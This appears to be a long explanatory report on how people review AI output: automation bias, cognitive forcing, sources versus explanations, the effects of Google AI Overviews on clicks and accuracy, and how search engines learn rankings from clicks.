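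This result shows how much of an expert's analysis an agent can determine, but it is not a rate of missed errors, because both options were defensible. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager would therefore have learned little by asking these specialists whether they had exercised independent judgment.

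The other common explanations have weaker support. Sánchez cites research showing that people are less vigilant when they are tired, interrupted or handling heavy caseloads, which should make AI errors harder to catch. But none of the experiments above varied how tired the participants were.

People are also likely to be less vigilant when errors are rare. Someone reviewing a system that is right 70 percent of the time sees about three errors in every ten outputs, while at 99.5 percent accuracy they see one in every 200 and have little reason to stay alert. This is difficult to test because if a system made errors 1 percent of the time, about two thirds of participants who each saw 40 cases would see no errors. Researchers therefore tend to use much higher error rates, which give participants more chances to become suspicious than they would get at work.

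Evans's worry that near-perfect prose makes a wrong answer look right is also mostly untested. Sánchez considers it plausible, but none of the studies in the review examined it. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy wording.

Loss of skill is a slower process, in which people who rely on a machine get worse at the work they need to understand to check its output. Sánchez found one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

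The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. Doctors find more adenomas with AI. In one randomised trial, they found at least one in 54.8 percent of examinations with AI and 40.4 percent without it. If the loss is real, it matters most when the AI is unavailable or fails to mark a growth.

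### Checks that people skip

Some errors take no special skill to catch. A lawyer can look up whether a court case exists in a minute or two. Yet Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents that cite cases invented by AI. The courts treated these as failures of professional checking and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. The sanctions don't measure how often lawyers skip the check, because an invented case that a lawyer finds in time never reaches a court. But they do show that lawyers sometimes skip a check even when it is quick, familiar and professionally required.

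Blanchard and colleagues divide catching an error into three steps: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on the result. The lawyers stopped before the second step. Some of Schlicker's participants failed at the third step because they classified a recording correctly but then switched to the AI's answer.

Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. They also found that when people learned where a system tends to fail, they caught more of its errors in three different kinds of task. This difference makes sense, because a general warning gives people no reason to check one answer more than another.

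General training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who saw the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians from being misled.

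### Deciding before seeing the answer

One popular remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they can continue. In the simplest version, they write down their own answer before they see the machine's. This should prevent anchoring, because they haven't yet seen an answer to anchor on.

Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half their participants classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's classification, which did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, those who answered first were right 52 percent of the time after seeing the AI's classification, compared with 65 percent for those who saw it from the start. The researchers had expected answering first to improve accuracy. Writing down an answer does not help someone who then concludes, by the 8-to-1 reasoning above, that the machine is more likely to be right.

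In the coding-agent trial, the agent's preference also made specialists 53 percentage points more likely to switch from a position they had already taken.

Other forms of cognitive forcing require people to answer questions about the machine's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, and another had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

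People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than answering no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but their results give little reason to expect them to work better than asking no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

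Ghosh and colleagues cite a more encouraging earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In it, cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did, although people disliked the versions that worked best.

A stricter arrangement keeps the first answer fixed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that the person and the AI assess each case independently, and that someone the AI has not influenced makes the final choice. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80 percent of the time on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They agree in 68 percent of cases and are right in 94 percent of those. If a second doctor of the same ability settles the other 32 percent without seeing either answer, overall accuracy rises to about 90 percent.

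In this arrangement, nobody sees the AI's answer before judging, so it cannot influence their judgment. However, one person must do the full work on every case, and a second person must do it on about a third of them, so the arrangement suits important decisions better than routine drafts. The gain also shrinks if the doctors and the AI find the same cases difficult.

### Giving people something to check against

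Chatbots often explain their answers, and many now also link to sources. Both make checking quicker, but they affect people differently. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

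The three groups were about equally accurate overall but differed greatly in the errors they made. The shares of errors caught and right answers rejected in this table are approximate because they are derived from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate.

| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
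| Whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 2% |

People with the AI explanation missed most of the errors, but were just as confident in their judgments as the others. They also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The differences came mainly from longer answers, such as lists and summaries, where people with the whole article were clearly more accurate than those with the explanation.

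The test put explanations at an unusual disadvantage. Irons and colleagues had told a small language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its explanations sometimes disputed the answer. Participants, however, believed that a second AI was checking whether the answer was correct, and they could not open the article themselves. A stronger model told to look for errors might help people much more. Still, the results fit Blanchard and colleagues' review, which found that sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Readers can use a passage from the article as evidence to check the answer, while an explanation gives them another conclusion to accept or reject.

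People can also direct their effort better if the uncertain parts of an answer are marked. Blanchard and colleagues count such marks among the cues that have changed people's behaviour, as highlights did for van Tellingen and colleagues' translators. But if a system is confident about a wrong passage, the passage will be unmarked and readers may skim it, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done with unmarked images.

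### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A system can also refer only its low-confidence cases to a reviewer. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. It refers the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of the errors. If the reviewer catches half of those errors, 30 are removed and 70 remain, including 40 that nobody looked at. Reviewing every case at the same catch rate would remove 50 errors but take five times as much work. Referral is therefore efficient when errors are concentrated in the low-confidence cases, but it leaves high-confidence errors unreviewed.

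People may catch fewer than half the errors, since the cases an AI is unsure about are often hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure. When people saw the model's top two answers, they adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong, so they were only about 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. Seeing the two answers made people much more accurate on questions the model got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong.

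This suggests referring cases to a person without showing the machine's answer. The person then judges afresh the cases where the machine's judgment is weakest. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, but the total time may still be acceptable if only a fifth of the cases need it.

### Planting known errors

An organisation seldom knows how many errors its reviewers miss, because missed errors look the same as correct outputs in its records. It can find out by planting errors. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, did this at Duolingo, the language-learning company where they work. Many universities accept Duolingo's online English test. An AI system checks for copy-typing, in which test takers type out text from another source instead of composing it. When the system raises an alert, a trained supervisor reviews a video of the test and decides whether to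 uphold the alert.

*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on supervisors who review alerts about cheating on tests. Researchers attached false alerts to 170 completed tests that showed no sign of cheating, then mixed them into the supervisors' normal work without telling them. The test takers kept their results. The supervisors rejected only half of the false alerts, even though they regularly scored above 90 percent on the company's own accuracy checks.

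The instructions were part of the problem. They listed irregular typing as evidence of copy-typing, so a supervisor could confirm an alert by pointing to the same signal that had triggered it. Duolingo removed that item and told supervisors to reject an alert unless the video showed suspicious behaviour. When the researchers repeated the experiment a few months later with another 170 tests, supervisors rejected 71 percent of the false alerts.

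Supervisors also rejected more of the AI system's real alerts after the change, 13 percent instead of 9. Belzak and colleagues see this as a trade-off, in which more caution about false alarms lets more cheating through, but they acknowledge that they don't know which real alerts were correct. The figures are equally consistent with supervisors catching more false alarms without letting more cheating through. Suppose 18 percent of the real alerts were false alarms, and supervisors rejected these as often as the planted ones but never rejected a correct alert. The rejection rate for real alerts would then have risen from 9 to 13 percent, as observed.

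The two experiments took place at different times with different tests, so something other than the instructions may have caused part of the improvement. But the change took almost no effort, and it gave supervisors a specific question to answer from the video, which is a more concrete form of cognitive forcing than asking people to think harder.

Planted errors can also show who suffers from careless review. In the first experiment, supervisors rejected 68 percent of false alerts about American, Canadian and French test takers but only 18 percent of those about Chinese test takers. After the change, the figures were 87 and 71 percent. Each group had 30 people or fewer, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the first gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

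Small samples are a bigger problem when grading individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will catch at least seven out of ten planted ones about 17 percent of the time, and so may look competent by luck. Planted errors also need to resemble real ones. If reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors, their scores will rise even if they catch no more of the real ones.

### Rejecting output that is right

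People who are taught to be suspicious may also reject good output. Schlicker's participants did this while the AI was still working well. It was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, but they scored only 81 percent with its help. They must have rejected about a tenth of its right answers if they never caught its one wrong answer, or about a fifth if they always caught it.

False rejection may also explain why a strong system sometimes gives people little help. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions. The trial did not measure which of these happened, and GPT-4 is now several generations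 old.

People can also reject a tool before using it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents for a successful diagram. The average bid was 27 cents in the group that saw one failure, 24 cents in the group that saw three and 21 cents in the group that saw five.

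If participants had expected to succeed as often as in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so the people who saw the best tool undervalued it most. Some caution was reasonable, since they had to write their own instructions and might do so badly. But each additional pair of failures lowered the bids by only about 3 cents, when it should have lowered them by about 10. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

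Whether a remedy is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the output is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a better system gave wrong answers 5 percent of the time instead of 30, and the people in Irons and colleagues' experiment judged right and wrong answers as accurately as before. Out of 1,000 answers, people shown the three paragraphs would accept about 10 wrong answers and reject about 150 right ones. People shown the AI explanation would accept 30 wrong answers and reject fewer than 20 right ones. The paragraphs would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is surely true of a drug dose, but it may not be true of the location of a study on grouse.

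## What changes when a search engine gives one answer instead of a list?

Since 2024, Google has placed an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary search, which shows only ranked results, and from a chatbot, which shows only its reply. Users can still judge the results themselves because the list remains on the page, but they see the AI's answer first, and many read no further.

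### From ten pages to one answer

An Overview begins with an ordinary search. The engine retrieves pages that seem relevant, a language model writes an answer based on them, and the engine attaches links to some of the pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders don't know exactly what text Google's model receives, but Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, describe the steps in a similar system, which they built to search a catalogue of live events:

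1. A language model turns the user's message into a short search query.
2. The system represents the query and every event as lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then picks the events closest to the query.
3. A language model receives those events in order of closeness and writes a reply based on them.
4. The user sees the reply, with the list of events beside it.

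With ten plain results, the owner of the broken washing machine had to compare the pages, notice any disagreement and choose one. The language model behind an Overview does all this before the owner starts reading. This can help, because a model can read every retrieved page, while many people in Guan and Cutrell's experiment looked at the right result in fourth place and still passed over it. But the owner no longer sees the alternatives the model chose between.

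The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, originally a New York Times article, describes a search for when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's AI Overview gave only one year, 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the three linked pages, from Wikipedia, gave both years, so anyone who read it would have known that the date needed checking.

The writing step can also spoil a good search. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's site, which lists Ma among its members, but the Overview reported no record of his induction. The link alone would have been more useful.

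An answer can also hide how weak its source is. Thomas Germain, a podcast host at the BBC, published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists, with Germain in first place. A day later, Google's answer repeated it. In a list of results, readers would have seen that the ranking came from Germain's own website, and would have had a good reason to doubt it. Google replied that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make.

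Users who look further down the page can still catch some errors. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the Overview answered that there were no credible reports of his death. Just below it was a newspaper headline about the death, which served as a check only because Punwasi read it.

### How often people open the pages

Most people don't open a page after seeing an AI Overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18 percent of their searches produced an Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1 percent of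 visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16 percent for pages without one.

The Pew study is observational, so it can't show that Overviews caused the difference. Google shows Overviews more often for long queries and questions, and people might click on fewer results for those anyway. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for query features like these and for each person's habits, but the searches could have differed in other ways. The researchers also had to collect the results pages again in April to find out which searches had an Overview, so they probably misclassified some.

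A later randomised experiment gives much stronger evidence. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them and removed every AI Overview for 374, moving the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

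Google produced an Overview for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview averaged 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to other sites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had removed it. With the Overview, 72 percent of searches led to no such click, compared with 54 percent without it. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. In a later summary of the research, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8 percent and report that links inside Overviews received about 8 percent of all clicks.

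The loss of clicks came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. There, people made 0.32 clicks with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When the Overview was further down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. This looks like position bias, but Google decides where each Overview goes, so the searches with a lower Overview may have differed in kind.

People who lost their Overviews didn't seem to miss them. Over 95 percent of people in each group noticed no change or weren't sure, and both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding information. So Overviews changed what people did without making search feel better or worse. The experiment did not test whether people ended up with correct answers.

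Participants with AI Mode gave lower ratings, about 3 out of 5. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory. Stephanie Wang and colleagues found something similar in another randomised experiment with 1,100 people. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience"* (Lazuk, 2026) reports that removing Google's AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while AI Mode alone lowered it by 18.8 points and reduced trust and satisfaction. Participants complained that they saw fewer sources and had trouble reaching particular websites.

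However, a single answer does not always keep people from the sources. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment on The Washington Post's website in October and November 2024, covering 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's archive. About 27,000 saw ordinary results, and the others also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five articles.

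When readers got an AI answer, the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, but 14 percent of searches led to a click on an article cited in the answer. These readers opened 18 percent fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so they opened 6 percent more articles in total.

People who search a newspaper's archive probably want to read articles, while many people who use Google want a single fact. That may explain why the newspaper's readers used the cited links so much more than Pew's panel did. Lee and colleagues also report that readers consumed 82 percent more information, but this figure counts every AI answer shown, whether or not anyone read it. They did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether readers understood them.

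### More right answers, weaker support

If few people open the sources, the accuracy of the Overview itself matters more. Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building and checking AI systems, measured it at the request of The New York Times. In October 2025, Oumi asked Google 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI. It asked them again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent, according to the Miami Herald.

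The finding about support rests on much less evidence than the finding about accuracy. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, shows that the 37 and 56 percent come from only the 158 questions for which the researchers could reliably collect the answer and its sources both times. Both figures are shares of all answers, and as shares of the right answers they would be about 42 and 60 percent. An increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. In a larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 answers, 91 percent were right, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported.

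Full support is a strict standard because every claim in the Overview has to pass, including details nobody asked for. The 1,609 Overviews contained about three claims each, and the links supported 67 percent of the claims. If each claim had a 67 percent chance of support independently of the others, only 0.67³, or 30 percent, of three-claim answers would pass. Longer answers would score worse even if each claim were equally well supported. Oumi also compared claims only with the passage each link pointed to, so a reader might find the support elsewhere on the page. AI models did the judging, and people checked only a small sample of the results.

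Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". Webb replied that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by at most about 3 percentage points. This answers the complaint about wrong answers but not the one about ordinary searches. Many of those are probably easier than SimpleQA's questions, and others, such as which washing machine to buy, have no single right answer to score.

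Fewer errors help people who never check, but weaker support makes the remaining errors harder to find. The table scales Oumi's 158-question comparison up to 1,000 answers, on the assumption that wrong answers never have full support.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and fully supported | 520 | 380 |
| Right but not fully supported | 370 | 560 |
| Wrong | 110 | 60 |
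| Chance that an answer without full support is wrong | 23% | 10% |

If a reader opens the links and finds that they don't fully support the answer, the chance that the answer is wrong is one in ten with Gemini 3, down from nearly one in four with Gemini 2. A reader who investigated every such answer would now have to check about ten to find one error, instead of about four. After enough false alarms, a sensible reader might stop treating missing support as a warning, and would then miss the 60 wrong answers.

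Links may reassure even people who don't open them. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) cites a large American experiment by Li and Aral in which links and citations raised people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or invented.

### When the answer is false and the source is one click away

Møller and colleagues tested whether people check an answer when the source is right beside it. They asked 917 people in the United States and Britain a total of 8,253 questions about news videos, such as which gallery thieves broke into during the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Everyone could watch the videos, and some could also question an AI assistant that had access to them. Each person completed three rounds, and for one group the researchers told the assistant to give plausible but false answers in the last round. It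 did so more than 90 percent of the time.

The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. The table gives approximate accuracy for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% right | 50% right |
| Helpful assistant | 93% right | 85% right |
| Assistant giving false answers | 81% right | 17% right |

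People who watched the relevant part of the video lost little when the assistant gave false answers. But in the last round, 60 percent of the answers about longer videos in the group with the false assistant came from people who hadn't watched that part. Some people did become suspicious. People asked the assistant and then checked the video for about 10 percent of answers with the helpful assistant and 14 percent with the false one. For short videos, the share rose from 8 to 16 percent.

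People's confidence averaged around 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, false or absent, and it was only slightly lower among those who had skipped the relevant part. The overconfidence did not come from the AI alone, since people who skipped that part without an assistant were also far too confident and were right only about half the time.

Participants chose whether to watch, and the more careful ones probably watched more, which may explain some of the difference between the columns. The participants were also paid online workers, who may be quicker than most people to rely on AI. The assistant went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong without warning, after two rounds in which trusting it had worked, whereas a search engine is more likely to mix a few wrong answers among many right ones. Even so, the experiment shows automation bias in a case where checking required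 only a few minutes of watching and no expertise.

### Asking for a list or choosing from a menu

In a conversational search, people also see only what they think to ask for. Allu and Kagan tested this with 362 residents of New York and New Jersey, who searched a catalogue of about 4,000 real events in New York City for the one they would most like to attend. One group used ordinary filters for date and event type, and a box for searching by name. Another used a chat, and a third had both filters and chat.

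The researchers then asked participants to choose between a ticket and various sums of money up to $50. One in 20 received what they chose, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

| | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Search time in minutes | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
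| Types of event explored, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49% | 63% | 53% |

People with only the chat took longer and were less satisfied than those in either of the other groups. They also valued their event less than people who had both tools, but the difference in value between chat and filters could be due to chance. Among the 35 percent of participants who began with no particular event in mind, people with only the chat valued their choice about $16 less than people with only filters and $21 less than people with both. Participants who already knew what they wanted did about equally well in all three groups.

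The filters showed people that the catalogue contained music, sports, and arts and theatre. The chat showed only an empty box, and one user asked it for food events, which the catalogue didn't have. Chat users made about twice as many requests for things that weren't in the catalogue as filter users did. Chat users also tended to stay with one type of event, perhaps because exploring another meant writing a new request instead of clicking on a menu.

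The chat and the filters both showed ten events per page, so this experiment tests how people ask for candidates, not what happens when they get only one. It also provides little evidence about whether better AI would help. Allu and Kagan found no significant difference between an older OpenAI model and two newer ones, but the models only wrote the replies, and the same software chose the events in every case. A chat that began by describing the catalogue, or by asking what kind of evening the user had in mind, might avoid much of the problem.

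### The case for a single answer

A search can succeed without a click. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes can read the time on the results page and leave. Researchers call this good abandonment. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common it is at Microsoft in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*. Trained reviewers studied recordings of 6,904 searches and judged whether each had succeeded. They found that 53 percent of the 1,895 searches without a click had succeeded, while 6.5 percent of the 5,009 searches with a click had failed.

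The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these rates don't apply to all searches. The reviewers inferred success from what people did on the page, without asking them. Someone who read a false answer, believed it and left would look much like someone who had read a true one. Hwang and colleagues show that the number of clicks is a poor measure of success, but not that half of the people who leave without clicking have learned something true.

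Clicks can also be misread. Wang, Shi and colleagues note that a person who opens a page after reading an Overview may have found the answer inadequate, or may have liked it and become curious about something related. A fall in clicks may worry publishers, but it doesn't by itself show that users are worse off.

Caulfield, who teaches people how to judge information online and does occasional paid consulting for Google, argues that critics shouldn't reject AI answers just because they contain mistakes, since people who search for themselves make mistakes too. The fair comparison, in Caulfield's view, is between what someone understands after reading the AI answer and what a person of similar ability would have understood after searching. Caulfield admits not knowing how that comparison would turn out. Finding out takes time, because researchers have to watch people use both methods and then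 test what they know.

The video experiment shows that an assistant's value depends on what people would have done without it. People who skipped the relevant part of a longer video were right about 85 percent of the time with the helpful assistant and 17 percent with the false one. If an assistant behaved like the false one for a share e of questions and like the helpful one for the rest, their accuracy would be 85 − 68e percent. People who skipped that part and had no assistant were right 50 percent of the time, so even an assistant that gave false answers to almost half the questions would be an improvement. But people who watched it were right 86 percent of the time without any help. If an assistant leads them to stop watching, their accuracy falls slightly when the assistant is helpful and much more when it isn't.

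A few experiments have made comparisons similar to Caulfield's. Møller and colleagues describe one by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which people who searched with a language model worked faster than people using ordinary search and were about as accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. In other studies from the United States and Britain, people learned about politics roughly as well from chatbots as from Google Search. So far, conversational answers seem to save time and match ordinary searching on average, but they lead to more mistakes when the AI is wrong.

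In *Blue Links Matter*, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington defend the list because people need to be able to trace a claim to its source, and an AI answer lets them avoid thinking about sources at all. Average accuracy doesn't measure this difference. In December 2024, they asked Google how many American presidents had graduated from their university. The correct answer is none, but the AI Overview named four, including George Washington, who died before the university existed.

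They also found that small changes in a question could reverse the answer. In January 2025, they asked Google whether the singer Ed Sheeran had a song called "The Crow". Each time they tried, Google answered yes when the title was in quotation marks and no when it wasn't. A user who asked only once would have had no sign that the answer depended on punctuation.

These examples are nearly two years old, and Google's answers have become more accurate since. But the argument about sources doesn't depend on a high error rate. If 91 percent of answers are right, the reader still needs a way to identify the other 9 percent, which requires sources that support the right answers and not the wrong ones. Bergstrom and West do accept that language models are useful for tip-of-the-tongue searches. ChatGPT once gave them the term "power mean" for a half-remembered mathematical idea, and they then found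 a trustworthy explanation through ordinary search.

Caulfield's comparison seems right for a simple question with a settled answer, where most searchers would have taken the top result anyway. It is less convincing when sources disagree or a mistake would be serious, since reading several pages may show the searcher that the question is open. An average test score could miss this, because someone who is rightly unsure may score no better than someone who guesses. Caulfield would probably agree that the score is too narrow, since he defines understanding as knowing the evidence and debate around a question, not just believing the right conclusion.

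Bergstrom and West also argue that if nobody follows links, people will have little incentive to publish good work. The loss of visits so far may vary a great deal from site to site. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate that Overviews reduced visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5 percent, though Google disputes the measure. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so it can survive such a loss more easily than a site that depends on advertising. If enough of those sites closed, the Overviews would get worse, because Google's model would have fewer good pages to draw on.

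## What does a system learn from the choices of its judges?

Fewer clicks also give a search engine less to learn from. When someone skips two results and clicks on the third, the engine can record the choice and use it to rank results for other people, so the users who filter out its errors are also training it. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, by rewarding the kinds of reply that people prefer.

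Learning from its judges' choices often improves a system's output. But the system also learns from their mistakes, and it may come to produce errors that those judges are bad at catching.

### Turning clicks into preferences

A click on its own is weak evidence that a page is good, because people favour results near the top and become less strict when the whole list is poor. Comparing the clicked result with the ones the searcher passed over is more informative. Suppose someone clicks the first, third and fifth results. People mostly read down the list, so this person probably saw the second and fourth results and chose not to open them. The search engine can infer that they preferred the third result to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth.

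Joachims and colleagues tested this rule on the clicks of their Cornell students. When a separate judge preferred one of two snippets, the preference inferred from the clicks was the same 80.8 percent of the time. Two judges agreed 89.5 percent of the time, so the clicks were nearly as good as a second judge's opinion.

A search engine can also learn from searches without a click. Someone might type "oed", click on nothing, then type "oxford english dictionary" and click on a result. The engine can infer that the clicked page would have been a good answer to "oed", even if those letters appear nowhere on it. In the Cornell data, judges agreed about 84 percent of the time that a result clicked in a later search was better than the top two results of an earlier search without clicks.

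The rule for skipped results never produces a preference that supports the existing order. A click on the top result produces no preference, since there is nothing above it to skip. An engine that learned only from these preferences could satisfy many of them simply by reversing the list.

### Correcting for position

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) instead use every click and correct for how likely people were to see the result. In their basic model, searchers click a result if they see it and find it appealing, so dividing the share who click it by the share who see it gives its appeal.

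| | Upper result | Lower result |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a searcher sees it | 90% | 30% |
| Times seen | 900 | 300 |
| Clicks | 90 | 45 |
| Clicks per time seen | 10% | 15% |

The upper result gets twice as many clicks, but the lower one appeals to a larger share of the people who see it, so the engine should swap them. To work this out, the engine gives each click a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a searcher sees the result. The upper result's 90 clicks count as 90/0.9, or 100, and the lower result's 45 clicks count as 45/0.3, or 150. These are the numbers of clicks to expect if everyone saw both results. Researchers call this inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that a searcher sees the result.

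The engine can't see where people look, but it can estimate these chances by moving a result. Suppose it sometimes swaps the upper and lower results, and the share of searchers who click on the upper one falls from 9 percent to 3 when it is in the lower place. The result itself hasn't changed, so people must be seeing the lower place only a third as often. The engine needs only this ratio to correct the click counts. Leaving the 90 clicks alone and multiplying the 45 by three gives 90 and 135, so the lower result still comes out 1.5 times as appealing.

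Rare clicks low on the page can make the estimates unstable. If one searcher in a hundred sees a result, a single accidental click on it counts as 100. Joachims and colleagues suggest capping the weights, which brings back a little of the position bias but makes the estimates steadier. In their simulations, the uncorrected method did better than the corrected method without a cap when there were few clicks. With more data, the corrected method kept improving while the uncorrected one hardly improved, because extra clicks with the same bias don't remove it.

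They also tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. They swapped results for seven days to estimate how often people saw each position, then trained a new ranking on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days. In a live comparison, the new ranking did significantly better than the engine's existing hand-tuned one.

### Results that look better than they are

The correction shows how appealing a result is to the people who see it, but an appealing result can still be wrong. Suppose the lower result in the example has a title that promises a complete answer, but only 40 percent of the people who open it find what they need, compared with 80 percent for the upper result. Out of 1,000 people who saw each result, 150 would open the lower one and 60 would find the answer, while 100 would open the upper one and 80 would find it. Ranking by corrected clicks would put the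 upper result second even though it is more useful.

Random mistakes do much less damage. If people click on all wrong results equally often, and less often than on right ones, the errors cancel out with enough data and the engine still learns the best order. In the simulations, the corrected method clearly outperformed the uncorrected one even when about 60 percent of clicks went to irrelevant pages. But if some wrong results are more attractive than others, collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

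A search engine can detect some clicks on poor results by looking at what people do next. Someone who opens a disappointing page often goes back and tries another. At Cornell, preferences inferred from a searcher's last click on a list of results matched the judges' preferences 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those inferred only from earlier clicks. But a searcher who believes a false page has no reason to go back, so their last click counts in the page's favour.

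### Paid raters and language models

Search companies therefore also pay people to rate results under written guidelines, as Google did with the contractors Norvig described. Under Google's published guidelines, raters assess both the quality of a page and how well it meets the searcher's need. A rater who opens the page and checks who wrote it can mark down a result that attracts clicks with a misleading title.

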